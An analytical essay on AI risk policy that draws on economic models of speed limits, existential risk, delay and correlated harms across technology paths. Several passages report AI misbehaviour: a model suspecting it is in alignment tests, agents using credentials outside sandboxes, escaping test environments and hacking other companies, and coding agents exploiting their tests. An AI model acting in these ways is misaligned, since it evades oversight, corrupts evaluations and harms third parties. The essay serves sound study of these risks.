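Testing in 2026 has produced useful evidence about some specific dangers of AI, such as the risk that a chatbot might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is an example of lab learning, and it put nobody outside the laboratory at risk. But the results on mid-2025 models took more than half a year to produce, and companies had released stronger models by then.

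Tests of how an AI system behaves have a different weakness, because the system may recognise the test. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

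Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 looked encouraging. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computer environment meant to contain the model), it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Help Net Security reported in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, that the model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

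Suspicion makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety, though it does not prove that a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. If a system has a 0.4 chance of being harmful, and tests would catch a harmful system nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.06. If a harmful system would usually recognise the tests and behave well in them, so that they would catch it only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.375.

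Laboratory work on AI is also less separate from the outside world than the models assume. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Testing a sufficiently capable system can cause some of the harm that delaying its release is meant to prevent.

The evidence supports using lab tests to answer narrow questions, such as whether a model helps novices with a particular task. Tests before release can't settle how a capable agent will behave once people rely on it, though they are still worth running. Waiting for a clear result on that question would delay the benefits without removing much doubt.

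### A limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator may not know how people will learn about a technology's harms, and may know less than the company building it. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, looks for a policy that works tolerably well anyway. Their model allows for learning by doing, as a company scales the technology up, and learning by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. The two can interact. For example, a side effect might take years to appear and then change how people interpret earlier observations.

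The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody can scale it back once it has grown. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand the technology, either because others bear some of the harm or because the company captures a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator could use taxes, subsidies, fixed caps or a mix of these.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses only what it knows to work out how far it would scale the technology if it ran the company itself. It caps the company at that level and charges nothing for scaling up to it. As evidence arrives, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it where it is.

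In the reactor example with learning by using, irreversible adoption and μ = 0.6, the regulator lets 67% of the economy use the design in the first period. If no harm appears, it raises the cap to 100%. If harm appears, adoption stays at 67% because the country can't reverse it.

Their first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit, where the worst case is taken over every way the company might learn and every degree of eagerness the model allows. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than its own plan, which is the cap. If the company knows more, it may choose to stop below the cap. Since it is keener to expand than society is, news bad enough to stop it would also have given society reason to stop. The company's private knowledge therefore never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own plan would.

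The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A bonus for companies that reach the cap might offer the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later want to cancel it, because a company with bad news would stop sooner without it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has the best worst case and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

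Both theorems leave out things that matter for AI. They assume a single company, so no rival abroad can overtake it while it waits, and a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. They establish what form the limit should take, but its level still depends on the regulator's beliefs about harm, and a regulator confident that harm is unlikely would set the cap too high to restrain the company.

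Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight. They wrote in June 2026 that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that scaling them up had taught people a lot. This supports the case for learning about the systems of those years by using them. It is weaker evidence that the risk was worth taking, because a gamble can turn out well even if the odds were bad.

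### When faster progress is safer

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a country is safe while it waits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead start from a world that already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons. They study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, and argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely.

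In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk on the way from one level to another is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

total risk = ∫ (yearly risk at A) / (speed of progress at A) dA.

Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous period in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. If the period lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance is about 4.9%. If progress stops halfway, the danger never ends, and the chance reaches about 65% after another thousand years. Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, and in that case faster progress brings safety sooner.

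Rising wealth is a reason to expect the risk to fall eventually. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk then rises at first and later declines. In one simulation that starts in 1949, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall around 2049. The chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

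Among other conditions, the argument requires progress to speed up across the board, including in the technologies and institutions that reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves only as time passes, perhaps because laws take time to write, while the dangerous technology speeds up. Survival is possible if that technology advances slowly, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances fast enough. Their result therefore does not support speeding up AI alone, and they say that favouring protective technologies may reduce risk more than speeding up everything.

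The wealth argument also requires governments to respond reasonably well, since a sufficiently extreme policy failure can reverse the result. Spending the extra output from new technology on safety must be able to make society safer. The value of an extra dollar must also fall fast enough as people grow richer, which in the model means by more than half when consumption doubles. Otherwise people keep choosing more consumption over safety, and catastrophe eventually occurs.

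Finally, the danger has to come mainly from living with a technology (state risk) rather than from developing it (transition risk). Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, and policy stays the same. Doubling the speed then multiplies the risk of each step by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 0, the risk per step halves. If ζ is 1, it stays the same, because each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens. If ζ is 2, it doubles, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

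In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state the conclusion more cautiously. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", and below that rate there is no trade-off between consumption and safety. Someone who wants to slow AI could accept the whole argument and still believe that AI is now advancing faster than the safest rate.

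### What a delay has to achieve

Slowing AI also prolongs exposure to other dangers that AI might help to reduce. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. If those other risks add up to 0.1% a year and superintelligent AI would remove them, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay therefore improves the chance of survival only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. People who put the risk from AI at 10% or more may think a delay could easily do so, provided the ten years are used well.

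How much a delay can achieve depends on how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and a limit on how far development falls behind. The cap is close to 1% a month, a figure the AI Futures Project gave as an example. The limit is 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

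In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so the company has to halve the danger nearly six times. If it used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the company has 30 months at most, and some of its computing power has to go to development.

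Under Gan's preferred plan, the company delays at the start, using all its computing power for safety, and then follows its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. It can keep using much of the rest to improve safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to fulfil both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

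Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. If it is half as productive as the main scenario assumes, the halvings take more than 34 months even if every chip is devoted to safety research. The regulator would then have to give up either the cap or the deadline.

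## How large the harm is compared with the gain

People who would put more research into a harmful technology and people who would abandon it often have harms of very different sizes in mind. In the running example, a harmful reactor design does $15 billion of harm a year and a round of research adds $10 billion of benefit, so one more round makes the design worth running. It is much harder to imagine an improvement to AI that would make up for permanently losing control of it. In Gans's model, the ratio of the harm, δ, to the benefit of one step, Δ, largely determines whether a path that has proved harmful should get most of the researchers or none of them.

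### Harms that another advance can outweigh

The table applies Gans's formulas to a country where A has advanced one step and proved harmful, while B has not advanced. Here Δ is 10 and h(s) = √s, and if B is harmful, it does as much harm as A.

| Harm (δ) | Net worth of A after one step | Net worth of A after two steps | Planner's share on A if B is certainly harmless | Planner's share on A if B has a 0.4 chance of being harmful |
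|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 81% | 91% |
| 12 | −2 | 8 | 20% | 91% |
| 15 | −5 | 5 | 3% | 80% |
| 18 | −8 | 2 | under 1% | 13% |
| 22 | −12 | −2 | 0% | 0% |

If the harm is below Δ, the country keeps using A despite the harm. A second step then has its usual value, and A gets most of the researchers because it is ahead. Gans sees no case for prohibiting such a technology, though there is still a reason to steer users towards a less harmful one.

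The planner doubles down on A when the harm is between Δ and 2Δ. In that range, the country would switch A off after one step, but a second step makes it worth running again. How far the planner goes depends on how doubtful the rival is.

When the harm is above 2Δ, A is still not worth running after a second step, and the model ends before a third. Research on A is worthless, so everyone moves to B.

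Two advisers could therefore accept the same model and agree that B has a 0.4 chance of being harmful, but one who expects a harm of 12 would recommend putting 91% of the researchers on A, while one who expects a harm of 22 would recommend putting none on A. Much smaller disagreements matter near the top of the middle range, where raising the harm from 15 to 18 cuts A's share from 80% to 13%. Few governments could estimate the harm of a new technology to within a fifth.

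### If research can continue for longer

The limit of 2Δ exists only because Gans's model stops after two rounds of research. If A could eventually advance four steps, its gains could outweigh any harm below 4Δ. A design that causes a harm of 35 would need three more steps to be worth running. If each attempt had an even chance of success, three in a row would succeed only one time in eight, and the country would get nothing from A in the meantime.

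The researchers could also spend those rounds on B. Suppose that whichever path they choose advances by three steps. A would then be worth 40 − 35 = 5, and an untested B would be worth 30 − 35μ on average. A is better only if μ, B's chance of being harmful, is above 25/35, or 0.71. This is the same threshold as in the two-step model, (δ − Δ)/δ, because A is still one step ahead. With more rounds of research, A's gains can outweigh larger harms, but A is no more likely to be the better choice. For very large harms, A is better only if B is almost certain to be harmful too. Even this comparison overstates the case for A, because it leaves out the country's option to try B early and drop it if it proves harmful.

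Steps may also shrink as a technology matures. If each step adds half as much as the one before, A's quality goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and never reaches 20. No amount of research could then outweigh a harm of 20 or more. If steps grow instead, a single advance might outweigh a harm that looks too large to overcome today.

### Harm that grows with the technology

In Gans's main model, better technology does no more harm than worse technology. This is plausible for some harms. A reactor that is cheaper to run, for example, need not release more radiation. Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that damage grows in proportion to quality, because they expect much of it to come from people misusing the same abilities that make a technology useful. An AI system that writes better, for example, can write more effective disinformation.

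Gans considers this case in an extension, where each unit of quality, Q, brings d units of harm, so a harmful path is worth Q(1 − d). The path is worth using at every quality if d is below 1, and at none if d is above 1. With d = 0.5, a harmful A is worth 5 after one step and 10 after two, so improving it is ordinary useful research. With d = 1.5, each step lowers its value. Research cannot turn a path that the country should switch off into one that it should run in either case, so the special reason to double down disappears.

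This can happen even if harm grows proportionally less than quality. In the reactor example, A has a quality of 10 and a harm of 15 before a second step raises its quality to 20. A is then worth running only if its harm stays below 20, which means the harm must rise by less than a third while quality doubles. For A to be worth more than an untested one-step B, which is worth 4 on average, A's harm must stay below 16, a rise of less than 7%. Doubling down on A therefore makes sense here only if the second step barely raises its harm.

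Harm could also grow faster than quality. Suppose a design brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6, and each doubling of quality doubles the benefit but quadruples the harm. The first version is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the next is worth 20 − 24 = −4. The best policy would be to keep the first version, but a government can do this only if it can stop people from adopting the higher-quality one.

### A planner who dislikes risk

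Gans's planner cares only about average outcomes and so is indifferent to risk. Economists often represent a dislike of risk with logarithmic utility, in which a 1% rise in income is worth the same at every income. An extra dollar is therefore worth half as much to a country that is twice as rich.

In this example, a small country earns 20 from everything other than its reactors, and whichever research it funds succeeds. In the first situation, A has advanced one step and has an even chance of causing a harm of 18. The country can fund a second step on A or a first step on B, which is certainly harmless. In the second situation, A is already known to cause a harm of 15, and B has a 0.3 chance of being equally harmful. The country can find out whether B is harmful only by relying on it. The last column of the table gives the certain income that a planner with logarithmic utility would value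 as highly as the gamble.

| Situation | Research | Income if things go well | Income if things go badly | Average income | Equally valued certain income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A may be harmful | Second step on A | 40 | 22 | 31 | 29.7 |
| A may be harmful | First step on B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A is harmful, B may be | Second step on A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A is harmful, B may be | First step on B | 30 | 15 | 25.5 | 24.4 |

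Risk aversion changes the decision in both situations, but in opposite directions. While A's harm is uncertain, a risk-neutral planner improves A and a risk-averse one develops the fallback. Once A has proved harmful, the risk-neutral planner gambles on B, while the risk-averse one prefers the improved A because its harm is known. Risk aversion raises the value of whichever option leaves the country better off in the bad case, so it doesn't always strengthen the case for diversification.

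Risk aversion also matters only when the stakes are large compared with the whole economy. If the country earned 2,000 from everything else, the planner with logarithmic utility would make the same choices as the risk-neutral one. Most decisions about power stations have small stakes relative to the economy, but decisions about a technology that could transform or wreck the whole economy have large ones.

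### When the possible harm is extinction

So far, harm and benefit have both been amounts of output, which one can subtract from the other. Extinction doesn't fit this scheme, because nobody would be left to enjoy the output. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. (The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).)

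In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The decision depends on v(c), the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, c. People should keep using the AI as long as

yearly risk × v(c) < yearly growth.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. At a yearly risk of 1%, one more year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and brings a gain of 10%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, which is more than the gain, and people should stop at once.

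At a risk of 1%, people should continue until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
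|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a γ of 2 or 3, people who are already rich gain little from becoming much richer, and they most want to stay alive to enjoy what they have. Jones (2025), in slides for a later talk, wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse.

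In Jones's fuller model, society can either adopt AI and face a one-off chance of extinction, or do without it and continue to grow by 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking for three possible rewards.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
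| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a life. With a γ of 2 or 3, people today are already close to that ceiling, so unlimited consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. For someone with these preferences, no increase in wealth would justify doubling down on a path with a 10% chance of causing extinction. A risk that large is like a harm above 2Δ in Gans's model, except that no number of further steps would make it worth taking.

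Longer lives can justify much more risk, because the gain, like the loss, is in years of life. In Jones's example, 1% of people die each year and people discount the future by another 1% a year, so a person's remaining life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Someone who cared only about staying alive would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction in exchange, because a 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as 50 years for certain. The extra consumption accounts for the rest of the 26.5% in the bottom row.

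Giving the future more weight makes the highest acceptable risk depend even more on whether people live longer. With a γ of 3, unlimited consumption and much less discounting, it falls to 0.9% if death rates stay the same but rises to 91% if they halve. Part of that increase comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. Jones finds that if the number of births is fixed and lifespans double, a planner who counts all lives equally would accept a risk of up to 50%.

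These figures are a poor guide to dividing research between paths, because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If a system without goals could find the same cures at less risk, only the additional benefits of agents would be a reason to build them. Jones also points out that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table shows as acceptable.

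### Whether AI becomes more harmful as it improves

The AI debate covers harms from all of these ranges. An assistant that makes mistakes in routine work may be worth using anyway, and a better version may do enough extra work to outweigh those mistakes. At the other extreme, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If agents brought even a 1% risk of extinction, an advance would have to be worth more than a year of output to make up for it. The case for doubling down is therefore much stronger for AI's everyday harms than for its possible catastrophes. The same agents may cause both, so a planner has to count them together.

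Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle whether these harms grow as models improve. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is persuasive for misuse, since any ability that helps an honest user can also help a criminal. But Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models added little to the danger from amateurs in biology. A single trial can't show a trend, and the result may not hold for stronger models or users with more training.

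The evidence on accidents is mixed. Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful and less offensive, so at least one everyday harm fell as the product improved. But agents that do longer tasks can go wrong in new ways. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which coding agents exploited the tests meant to measure their work. A programmer who gives such an agent a larger task can lose more if the agent passes the tests without solving the problem.

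As for loss of control, the newer version of Claude Mythos reached outside its sandbox in about a thirteenth as many of Anthropic's test scenarios as the earlier one, but it suspected it was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Even if it behaves the same way in real use, giving it more than about 13 times as many similar tasks would increase the total number of such incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One incident is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that agents' unauthorised actions can already harm other companies.

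Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models the link between the amount of AI in use and the risk of a common disaster. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity the agents divert, the more likely a disaster that destroys a fixed share of the whole economy's output. Pinter had no data on the size of these effects, so he asked several leading AI models for plausible values. Their twelve central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. A disaster would destroy 10–20% of output, so the expected loss is at most about 0.25% of output.

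The formulas also show how quickly that could change. In one of the twelve answers, agents divert 2% of capacity, the chance of disaster is 0.2%, and a disaster destroys a tenth of output. Doubling the economy's AI capacity while keeping everything else the same raises the diverted share to about 25% and the chance of disaster to 4.9%. The expected loss becomes 24 times as large, while output before any disaster rises by about 4%. The extra output still exceeds the extra expected loss, before counting the cost of the added capacity. Better AI, unlike more AI, can make disaster less likely in this model. If useful work became 4% more productive and capacity did not change, the agents would stop diverting capacity because useful work would be more rewarding. These figures rest on an AI model's guesses and on Pinter's assumption about how quickly the reward for diversion levels off, so they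 illustrate a possibility and are not a forecast.

To find out which pattern is right, researchers would need to measure benefit and harm together over several generations of models. Gans's main assumption is right if total harm stays the same when the value of the work people get from AI doubles, and Acemoglu and Lensman's is right if harm doubles too. Total harm depends on how often a task goes wrong, how much damage results and how many tasks people hand over to AI, and most tests measure only the first of these. For misuse, researchers could repeat the same laboratory trial with each new generation of models. For accidents, companies could report damage per million tasks, along with the number and value of the tasks. Pinter suggests measuring how much computing capacity agents divert and how that amount changes with firms' reward rules and market prices.

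Loss of control is the hardest harm to measure, because the most serious outcome can happen only once. Companies can count near misses, such as agents that get out of a test environment, and see whether these become rarer per task as models improve. But a capable system might cause fewer small incidents and still be more dangerous if it escaped control. Counting near misses would not reveal this, so any estimate of the largest harm will depend partly on judgement.

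## Whether the harms of different paths are linked

Gans assumes that whether A is harmful is independent of whether B is. This is a strong assumption for two technologies that do the same job. Light and heavy water reactors, for example, both leave waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. A country that gave up light water reactors because it could not store the waste would have the same problem with heavy water reactors. Two AI systems that learn from the same text may also pick up the same errors.

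### What A's harm reveals about B

Suppose there is a 0.25 chance of a flaw common to both reactor designs, such as waste that nobody can store, and each design has a separate 0.2 chance of its own flaw. The common flaw is present in 25 cases out of 100. Among the other 75, A has its own flaw in 15, and B has one too in 3 of those 15. So A is harmful in 40 cases out of 100, the same 0.4 as before, but B is also harmful in 28 of those 40. Once A proves harmful, the chance that B is harmful rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

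With a harm of 15, an untested one-step B is now worth 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −0.5 on average, so the country would do better to leave it off. Having B ready, which was worth 1.6 a year when the harms were independent, is now worth nothing. If the country can test B before relying on it, the fallback keeps half its value, 1.2 instead of 2.4.

A harmful two-step A is still worth 5, so the planner who put 80% of researchers on A when the harms were independent now puts all of them there. If the country can test B first, A's share rises from 32% to 83%.

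More generally, let ρ be the correlation between the two harms. The chance that both paths are harmful is μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). Dividing by μ, the chance that A is harmful, gives the chance that B is harmful after bad news about A:

μ + ρ(1 − μ).

In the example, ρ is 0.5. Gans's condition for giving A most of the researchers stays the same, except that this higher figure replaces μ. The table applies the condition to a case where the planner would otherwise favour B. In this case the harm is 12, each path starts with a 0.1 chance of being harmful, and a harmful two-step A is worth 8.

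| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that B is harmful once A has proved harmful | Average worth of an untested one-step B | Planner's share on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8.8 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 7.7 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 6.6 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 5.6 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 3.4 | 98% |

A correlation of only 0.07 is enough to move the majority from B to A. A planner who thinks the paths are nearly independent, and is slightly wrong, can therefore favour the wrong one.

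Evidence that A is safe also makes B more likely to be safe. In the reactor example, if the whole country uses A and no harm appears, B's chance of being harmful falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the value of an untested B rises from 4 to 7. B is therefore worth most as a fallback when A has caused no harm, which is when the country needs a fallback least.

Linked harms do not always favour doubling down. If the harm is 22, a harmful two-step A is still not worth running, and a B with a 0.7 chance of the same harm is worth −5.4. Research on either path is then a poor use of money, and the country should look for a third design or do without. It could also work on the common flaw, since removing it lowers the chance that both designs are harmful from 28% to 4%, while removing A's own flaws lowers it only to 25%. Safety research is therefore most valuable when it addresses a cause of harm that several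 paths share.

The harms can also be negatively correlated. Researchers might have two rival theories of what makes AI dangerous. Agents are dangerous according to one, and systems that only make predictions are dangerous according to the other. Evidence for the first theory would then count against the second. If A's harm proved that B was harmless, the planner in the reactor example would leave 3% of the researchers on A.

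Someone choosing a fallback should therefore consider how it might fail as well as how likely it is to. An unrelated design with a 0.5 chance of being harmful is worth 2.5 after A fails. The related design looked safer at the start, with a 0.4 chance of being harmful, but is then worth −0.5.

### Harm that people can stop and harm that they cannot

Suppose a country uses four paths, each with a 5% chance of being harmful. If the harms are independent, at least one path is almost certain to be safe, but there is a 19% chance that at least one is harmful. Both probabilities are lower if the harms tend to occur together.

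| Source of each path's 5% risk | Chance that at least one of four paths is safe | Chance that at least one of four paths is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Each path's own flaws | 99.999% | 19% |
| A common flaw (3%) and each path's own flaws | 97% | 11% |
| A common flaw only | 95% | 5% |

The first figure matters if the country can abandon a harmful path and repair the damage, because it then needs only one path that works. If a single disaster is final, every path the country uses must be safe, so the second figure matters. In that case, linked harms make disaster less likely, because four paths with one common flaw create only one chance of disaster, even though the link also makes the paths worse fallbacks for one another.

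Many technologies fall between these extremes. Suppose that one harmful path in ten causes a final disaster before anyone can stop it, and that the harms are independent. With one path, the country has a 0.5% chance of a final disaster and a 4.5% chance of having to stop with nothing else to use. With four, the chance of a final disaster rises to 2%, and the chance of being left without the technology falls almost to zero. Four paths are better only if a final disaster is less than about three times as bad as going without the technology, which may be true of a ruined industry but not of extinction.

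These figures apply to paths in use. A country could research all four but use only one, and turn to the next if it had to stop using the first. The chance of a final disaster would then stay close to 0.5%. For power stations, this approach gives most of the benefit of diversification at little extra risk. It works less well for AI if research itself is dangerous, and agents have already escaped from test environments.

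Being able to stop projects also weakens the effect that a link between them has on risk. Van Bekkum, Pennings and Smit (2009), in *A Real Options Perspective On R&D Portfolio Diversification*, study projects that a company continues only if the early stages go well. Holding several such projects reduces risk by more than conventional methods predict when they are positively correlated, but only slightly when they are negatively correlated.

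Part of the explanation is that the company drops failed projects, so it avoids losses that would have occurred together. Suppose two projects have values that follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.5. If the company can drop any project with a negative value, the correlation between what it receives from the two falls to 0.43. A correlation of −0.5 weakens to −0.31. This gives some support to diversifying across paths that are not fully independent, provided that a harmful path can be identified and dropped before it does harm.

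### The number of paths or the amount of activity

The 19% figure also assumes that each path brings its own 5% chance of disaster, however little the country uses it. Nick Bostrom describes invention this way in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where each new technology is a ball drawn from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing dangerous acts and at global governance.

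An extra research path adds a chance of harm if it counts as a separate draw from the urn. If each draw has a 5% chance of being a black ball, four draws have a 19% chance of producing at least one, and twenty have a 64% chance. But four designs that depend on the same discovery may share a flaw and so count as one draw. A new path may also produce the ball that protects people from a black one. And if researchers will eventually draw every ball anyway, working on several paths at once changes the order and timing of the draws more than the final result.

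Other dangers depend on the total amount of activity. Suppose that one path at full scale has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and the country divides the same activity equally among four paths. If the danger is a hidden design flaw that can cause a disaster at any scale, the overall chance rises to 19%. If each task or experiment adds the same small risk, the chance stays at 5%. If the danger on each path grows with the square of its activity, perhaps because only very powerful systems are dangerous, the chance falls to 1.3%. Diversification can therefore make a final disaster more or less likely, depending on where the danger comes from.

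Pinter's model belongs to the middle case because the chance of disaster depends on the total capacity that AI agents divert. Dividing the same agents among more companies would lower that chance only if it made the agents divert less.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several AI labs, where a catastrophe at any one destroys what all of them hoped to earn. In the main version of the model, the industry's total risk at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of labs. In an alternative version, each lab adds a fixed amount of risk. If every lab devoted half of its computing power to making its models more capable, the chance of catastrophe in the alternative version would be 37% with one lab, 60% with two, 75% with three and 84% with four.

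Labs also change their behaviour when rivals join. In the main version, each lab puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%, even though a fourth lab adds no danger at a given level of research. With more labs, each bears a smaller part of the danger it creates and has more rivals to beat. In the alternative version, labs may do less research as others join, but total risk still rises with every lab from one to five. So the number of developers can affect the risk even where the technical danger depends only on total activity.

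If all the labs instead published their capability findings immediately, they would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead. In Gan's model, they then slow to the pace they would have chosen together, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. The result is idealised because real companies publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. The probabilities also depend on an assumed 75% risk at full speed. But the result shows that giving up separate lines of research may reduce risk if competition between labs is the main source of danger.

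### When one loss can outweigh all the others

Diversification can fail even when harms are independent, if losses are heavy-tailed, which means that extremely large ones are not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to 1/√x, so that a loss four times as large is half as likely. If a country divides its activity equally among four such paths, each does a quarter of the damage it would do at full scale. A path must then go four times as badly wrong to cause a given total loss. That is half as likely, but it could happen on any of the four paths, so a very large loss is about twice as likely as it would be with one path.

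With a thinner tail, spreading the activity across paths reduces the chance of a very large loss, as it usually does. If the chance of a loss greater than x falls with the square of x, a loss four times as large is one-sixteenth as likely. When the activity is divided equally among four paths, a single path has to go four times as badly to cause the same total loss. Any of the four could do so, so the chance of a very large loss falls to about a quarter of what it would be with one path.

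Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove a strong version of this result in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022). They consider independent losses from the same Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, with a tail so heavy that the average loss is infinite. Spreading a fixed stake across several of these losses makes the total more likely to exceed any given threshold, so even someone who doesn't dislike risk would prefer a single path.

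A society cannot lose more than everything it has, so losses have a ceiling, their average is finite, and the theorem no longer holds exactly. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, reply that infinite tails may still be a reasonable approximation if the number of assets is small compared with the range of possible losses. Technology paths may fit that description, since a society has only a handful of them and the harm from one could range from a product recall to the end of civilisation. But nobody has enough data on AI disasters to estimate how heavy the tail is, so the theory shows only that spreading investment across paths could make matters worse.

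Insurers face the same problem. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden explain why insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when the market as a whole has enough capital to share the risk. Each insurer may gain nothing from taking on a few such risks, although all would gain if enough of them pooled their risks at once. The paper calls this a nondiversification trap, and it may give a central agency a reason to coordinate the insurers.

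The trap can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, meaning they can lose no more than their own capital. Limited liability describes the position of insurers and AI companies better than that of a social planner, who must count the losses a bankrupt company leaves to others. Any reason for a planner to avoid diversifying must therefore come from the heavy tail alone.

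### Whether AI systems fail in the same way

The best evidence of linked failures in AI comes from comparing the mistakes of large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

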